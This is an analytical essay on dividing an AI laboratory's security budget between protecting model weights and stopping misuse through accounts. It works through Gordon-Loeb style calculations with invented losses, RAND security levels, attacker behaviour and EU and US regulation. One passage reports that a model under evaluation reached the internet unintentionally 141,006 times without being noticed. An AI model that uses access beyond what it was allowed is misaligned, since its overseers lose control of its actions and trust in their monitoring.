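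(v − S(z, v))pℓ − z

The net benefit of security spending is greatest when one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two families of curves relating spending to the chance that an attack succeeds, the best amount is at most 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss without extra security. If an attack has a 50 percent chance of happening and a 40 percent chance of succeeding, and success would cost the company $10 million, the expected loss is $2 million. The company should spend at most about $740,000 on extra security.

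The original model has one loss and one budget. A laboratory that must protect its model weights and prevent misuse of agents through accounts can apply the same reasoning to each, then compare how much loss the last unit of effort prevents in each area.

### A worked example

The losses in this example are invented. Suppose that, after the subtraction for open-weight models, theft would cause losses of 400 a year and misuse 300 if the laboratory did nothing more. The laboratory has 100 units of effort to divide. Putting x units into preventing theft reduces the theft loss to 400e^(−x/40), and putting y units into preventing misuse reduces the misuse loss to 300e^(−y/20). It takes 40 units to cut the theft loss by 63 percent, but only 20 to do the same for misuse.

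The first unit spent on theft prevents a loss of about 10 (400/40), and the first spent on misuse prevents about 15 (300/20). Misuse should therefore get the first units even though its total loss is smaller. But its returns also shrink faster, and the two are equal when

10e^(−x/40) = 15e^(−y/20)

Replacing y with 100 − x and taking logarithms gives 3x/40 = 5 − ln 1.5, so x is about 61 and y about 39. The other rows of the table show the same calculation for cases where open-weight models halve one or both losses.

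| Theft loss and misuse loss at the start | Effort on theft | Effort on misuse | Total loss left | Loss the last unit prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 300 | 61 | 39 | 130 | 2.2 |
| 200 and 300 | 52 | 48 | 82 | 1.4 |
| 400 and 150 | 71 | 29 | 103 | 1.7 |
| 200 and 150 | 61 | 39 | 65 | 1.1 |

When free models halve both losses, the best split stays the same but the whole budget is harder to justify. If a unit of effort is valued the same as a unit of loss, the laboratory in the first row should expand its budget to about 146 units, while 105 would be enough in the last row. If free models cut both losses to a quarter, the right budget would be only about 63 units.

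The exact split matters much less than covering both routes. Dividing the 100 units evenly leaves a loss of 139, 7 percent more than the best split. Even a large mistake in the estimates raises the loss only slightly. If the theft loss is really 800 and the laboratory still puts 61 units into preventing theft, the total loss is about 5 percent higher than it could have been. But the total rises to 333 if the laboratory puts everything into preventing theft, and to 402 if it puts everything into preventing misuse. Whether theft deserves 55 or 65 percent is therefore not worth arguing over, at least while smooth curves describe the defences reasonably well.

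### Where smooth curves mislead

Partial progress on securing model weights may add no protection against a state, because a state's hackers may get past everything short of SL4, the level RAND designed to stop leading state groups' standard operations. A smooth curve, on which every unit of effort adds some protection, may therefore not describe this case.

Suppose that criminals and insiders cause 150 of the theft loss of 400, and that this part falls smoothly, as 150e^(−x/20). States cause the other 250, which stays constant until the laboratory has spent 90 units and reached SL4, then drops to 50. The loss from misuse follows the same curve as before.

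| Effort on theft | Loss to criminals and insiders | Loss to states | Loss from misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (about SL3) | 16 | 250 | 19 | 285 |
| 65 (between SL3 and SL4) | 6 | 250 | 52 | 308 |
| 90 (SL4) | 2 | 50 | 182 | 234 |

The compromise is the worst of the three because it takes 20 units away from preventing misuse and stops hardly any extra theft. The laboratory should choose SL4, even though that leaves a lot of misuse. But if the loss to states started at 150 and SL4 reduced it to 30, the totals would be 185, 208 and 214, and the laboratory should stop at SL3. The best choice changes when the loss to states is about 186, so in this case, unlike the smooth one, a moderate error in the estimate can lead to a badly wrong decision.

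A real laboratory can't reach SL4 in a year, so it will be in the middle row for some time whatever it decides. Spending money to get that far makes little sense unless the laboratory expects to go on to SL4.

The original model also leaves out how attackers respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) adds an attacker who keeps trying as long as another attempt is worth the cost. The defender's best choice is then always one of three: spend enough that attacking is no longer worth the cost, spend a smaller amount, or spend nothing. A small change in the system's initial vulnerability can make the best choice jump from one to another.

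In one of their examples, each attempt costs the attacker 1 and has a 75 percent chance of success before the defender spends anything. A breach is worth 10 to the attacker and costs the defender 10. As the defender spends more, the attacker at first tries more often, because each attempt is less likely to work. The number of attempts peaks when the defender has spent about 2.2 and drops to zero at about 6.9. The Gordon-Loeb calculation for the same defences puts the best level of spending at about 1.7, but the attacker would still be trying then, and the defender's total cost would be 8.6, more than the cost of about 6.9 to end the attacks.

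Deterring a state would cost far more. If the breach is worth 1,000 to the attacker, stopping the attempts costs about 750. A defender who would lose only 10 should therefore spend nothing, but spending 750 makes sense if the defender would also lose 1,000. The theft of a frontier model probably most resembles this last case, though intelligence services don't decide purely on profit.

The original model's other big omission is timing. Callegaro and colleagues point out that it is static, so it can't help anyone decide when to invest. In their version, defences become obsolete and each attack makes another more likely for a while. A defender who adjusts spending as attacks arrive does significantly better than one with a fixed plan. Adjusting this way works well for account safeguards, since a provider can move investigators the day after a new jailbreak spreads, but it works badly for weight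 security, because nobody can build an isolated data centre in a week and a theft may produce no warning.

Misuse defences also reduce harm every month, and a laboratory can correct its mistakes about them. Suppose it thinks misuse does 25 units of harm a month and the true figure is 50. If alerts and victims' reports reveal the error and it moves staff after two months, the delay has allowed about 50 units of extra harm. A laboratory that underestimates theft may learn of its mistake only after the model has been stolen and can't be recovered. This is a good reason to round theft estimates up, but not to put theft first regardless of the estimates, because a stolen copy loses its lead within months and a lot of the harm from misuse is permanent too.

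A change in technology can also make a laboratory's old estimates too high. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to several periods and lets the effect of spending change abruptly. In this version, a new technology can lower the best level of investment. An open-weight release that matches a laboratory's own model could also lower it, but by reducing the loss from a breach.

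### Controls that help on both routes

In the smooth example, putting ten more units into preventing theft cuts the theft loss by 22 percent, and putting ten more into preventing misuse cuts the misuse loss by 39 percent. Putting the ten units into a shared control is better than either if it cuts both losses by more than about 15 percent. Four kinds of control seem likely to exceed that threshold in most laboratories.

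| Control | Use against theft | Use against account misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Key management, such as keys that soon expire | An intruder can't reach the weights with an old key | A stolen customer key stops working sooner |
| Internal logging | Investigators can see who opened or copied the weights | Investigators can see which staff, contractors or agents misused a model |
| Staff and vendor access | Fewer people can copy the weights or sell a way in | Fewer people can use a model without its classifiers |
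| Account linking | The laboratory can find accounts that someone is using for distillation or to plan a break-in | The laboratory can ban a whole group at once |

Anthropic's push in the spring included several of these measures. The company reduced the number of people and automated systems with standing access to machines that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating.

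Vetting staff helps prevent both weight theft and account misuse, because a dishonest employee could steal the weights or lend somebody an unrestricted account. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and what the Financial Times called "tented spaces". The turnstiles mostly protect against theft, since an account can be misused from outside the building.

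Logs are useful only if somebody reads them. thezvi notes that a model in Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and that the company didn't notice until it searched its old records after the problems at OpenAI. A laboratory that pays for more logging should also pay for people or software to review the logs.

### Controls that conflict

Storing customers' requests helps investigators follow long attacks, but it also gives intruders more secrets to steal and adds the investigators to the insiders who must be watched. Storing less reduces both risks but makes attacks harder to detect and investigate, so someone has to decide how much to keep.

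The tightest controls on the weights can also weaken the safeguards against misuse. Researchers need a lot of access to a running model to build probes that detect misuse, so a laboratory that only lets staff send the model text and read its answers might end up with worse detectors. It could build a reviewed tool that returns only the values a probe needs, but this would take engineering time that neither the weight security team nor the misuse team will want to give up.

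Outside testing causes a similar problem. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models until it had agreed on stricter practices with the testers. The pause reduced the chance of another accident, but a laboratory that tests less also knows less about what a thief or an account holder could do with the model. It needs that knowledge for the second step of the procedure.

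### Four kinds of model

The table applies the same curves to four models, again with invented losses. The laboratory adds effort on each route until the last unit of effort prevents one unit of loss. This effort is in addition to the basic security that every machine in the company needs. The efforts for different models can't simply be added up, because one guard or classifier often protects several models.

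| Model | Theft loss | Misuse loss | Effort on theft | Effort on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model that free models match | 20 | 30 | 0 | 8 |
| Current public model | 200 | 300 | 64 | 54 |
| Restricted model | 500 | 100 | 101 | 32 |
| Internal model used for research | 600 | 40 | 108 | 14 |

For the old model, the first extra unit of theft protection would prevent a loss of only 0.5, so it isn't worth adding. The laboratory can move the weights to ordinary servers once it has checked that free models match the old model on dangerous tasks. It should still spend a little on preventing account misuse, because someone with a stolen key can run up a huge bill on an old model too.

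The current public model needs substantial effort against both weight theft and misuse through accounts. It has the most users and the most copies running on servers, and attackers of every kind can reach it. If it shares its weights with a restricted model, as Claude Fable does with Claude Mythos, the right effort on preventing theft rises from 64 to 101, the same as for the restricted model.

A laboratory with a restricted model has few enough users that people can review a much larger share of the suspicious sessions. Most of the misuse effort should go to securing partners' and suppliers' access, because outsiders got into Mythos Preview that way. Theft is the larger problem, and the smooth curve is least reliable for it. If the likely thief is a state, the laboratory has to choose between SL3 and SL4, and the 101 units in the table are only a rough guide.

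An internal model has no customers, so the only accounts belong to employees, contractors and the company's own agents. A laboratory that relies on a general index of ability can underestimate the loss if such a model is stolen. According to thezvi, Anthropic's internal "Model 2" is only about a month of progress ahead on a general index, but it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. A rival developer could use that difference to speed up everything else it builds, though a criminal would gain little from it.

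Laboratories also hold undisclosed discoveries made by their models. Faisal reports that the NSA warned on 2 December that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to the systems that encrypt data. An intruder looking for weights might find those discoveries on the same network. Open-weight models do not reduce the value of a discovery until somebody else makes it too.

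The third step also doesn't reduce losses from sabotage. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) argues that security will still matter if China catches up, because each side would then have more reason to damage the other's models. Someone who secretly altered an internal model or its training data could spoil months of research, and the existence of an equally good free model wouldn't reduce the laboratory's loss. For a model that does a large share of a company's research, sabotage may be a bigger danger than copying.

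RAND suggests that laboratories could protect potentially risky models by default until they have assessed them. This seems sensible for a new internal model, because its abilities are least certain when the fewest outsiders know it exists.

### What the experts disagree about

Anne Neuberger, the former US deputy national security adviser who criticised the laboratories' spending on security, also wants the government to make them do more. Mehta quotes her saying they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who has studied both companies' security, wants them to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten controls on suppliers and restrict what employees can reach. She accepts that these measures could slow the development of new models.

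Their case is strongest for reaching SL3. A laboratory below SL3 can lose its best model to one angry employee, and several measures that would prevent this also reduce account misuse. Their case is harder to judge beyond SL3. A low rating on RAND's scale shows that a laboratory is vulnerable to states, but not how much the next unit of effort would help, and the threshold example shows that it might not help at all. Neuberger's view also isn't independent of the scale, since RAND lists her among the experts who contributed to its 2024 study.

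Others are more worried about attacks on companies and public services. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) covers an open letter from August in which more than 100 signatories warned that AI-enabled attacks could soon threaten hospitals, technology firms and other businesses. The letter concerns society's defences more than laboratories' budgets, but anyone who accepts its warning has a good argument for putting account safeguards first. Attackers are already using hosted agents to break into organisations, while nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model.

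The main weakness of this position is that some attackers will switch to open-weight models. It also tends to give priority to harms that leave records. A laboratory that plans only for catastrophes could make the opposite mistake and treat hundreds of break-ins a year as someone else's responsibility. thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic's August risk report leaves cyberattacks out of its main threat models, apparently because they aren't catastrophic enough on their own.

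A third group doubts that any company can protect its weights fully without the government. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American laboratories to have the option of SL5 within three years. She says that SL5, unlike SL4 and below, will require industry and government to work together. But she thinks the government's usual methods would suit the industry poorly. Security clearances take too long, many of the technical staff aren't US citizens, and the strict separation of information in secret programmes would slow research too much. She isn't sure a laboratory could even keep running its models for customers at SL5.

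Rosen also wants the government to give laboratories classified threat assessments and specialist help. That could be useful well before SL5, since a laboratory that knows which groups are targeting it can make a much better estimate in the second step.

If Thiergart is right, a single laboratory shouldn't treat SL5 as an option in next year's budget. It can pay for preparation, such as designing data centres that could later be isolated, and spend the rest on security measures that help sooner. Her argument is no excuse for staying below SL3, because she says a company can reach that level alone.

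### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers both protecting model weights and preventing misuse of agents through accounts. The Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when enforcement of the Act's rules for these models starts.

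A company that signs the Code has to name the attackers it intends to stop from stealing model weights, including insiders, and choose defences to match. ASIS, an association of security professionals, says the measures for unreleased models include a register of every device and location that holds the weights, a ban on copying them to unmanaged devices, and data centres that only essential staff can enter. The company also needs safeguards against misuse that still work when people try to get round them. The Code's examples include filtering outputs and offering API access only to vetted users.

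The Code doesn't set a RAND level or specify how to divide a budget. Its version of the third step exempts a model from the security measures if at least one open-weight model is more capable. This is reasonable for most old models, but it could be too lenient for one that trails an open-weight model in general ability but is still better at long attacks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and reduce catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the level of protection. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most of the account misuse that Anthropic has reported falls far below that threshold. Theft of the weights must be reported only if it results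 in death or injury, so the act might not require a company to report that a foreign intelligence service had quietly stolen its weights.

New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California generally gives them 15 days.

Congress hasn't passed a law setting minimum security for model weights or against misuse through accounts. Neuberger would make stronger security compulsory, while Thiergart has suggested rewards, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations, for companies that reach a certain security level. Rewards tied to RAND's levels would push laboratories towards protecting weights, since catching misuse counts for almost nothing on that scale. A government that wanted both would need a separate measure for account safeguards, such as how quickly a provider stops an attack.

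### What the laboratories spend

No frontier laboratory appears to publish its security budget or how it divides the money between protecting weights and preventing account misuse. The most informative figure comes from Anthropic, which moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy during its spring push. It also moved some researchers from training models to safeguards and security, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

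If each of the 150 engineers cost $500,000 a year and spent three months on this, the total was about $19 million. Both assumptions are guesses, and the figure leaves out the cost of the researchers and the delayed products. It also can't be split between protecting weights and preventing account misuse, because some of the work helped with both and some, such as reliability, may have helped with neither.

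OpenAI has announced a much larger sum for a different purpose. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the money will provide AI tools, training and technical help to organisations that run essential services, beginning in the United States. This could reduce the harm from both stolen weights and misused accounts, since a water company with better defences is harder to attack with any model. But the money isn't for protecting OpenAI's own weights or monitoring its accounts, so it is weak evidence of the company's own priorities.

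### When to move effort

A laboratory should redo the estimates whenever it finishes a major model or an open-weight developer publishes one. It should move effort towards protecting the weights if its newest model is well ahead of open-weight models on dangerous tasks, especially if it decides to hold that model back. It should also do so if open-weight releases slow down or stricter account safeguards start to keep serious attackers out, because either change makes theft more attractive. More job applicants with false identities, or an intruder looking for credentials that give access to the weights, would also be warning signs. Government help that made SL4 much cheaper could justify a large move at once, because the laboratory could then reach the threshold.

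A laboratory should shift effort towards preventing account misuse if outside researchers keep finding attackers that it missed, or if attackers reach more victims before each ban. It should also put any additional effort there if it has completed SL3 and can't afford SL4, or if its lead over open-weight models has shrunk, because a smaller lead reduces the value of stolen weights more than the value of account access. If an open-weight model matches the laboratory's best model on every dangerous task, theft and account misuse both do less harm, and some staff could move to other work, such as helping defenders fix their systems.

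A year without a known theft is not a good reason to take effort away from protecting the weights, because a theft can easily go unnoticed for that long.
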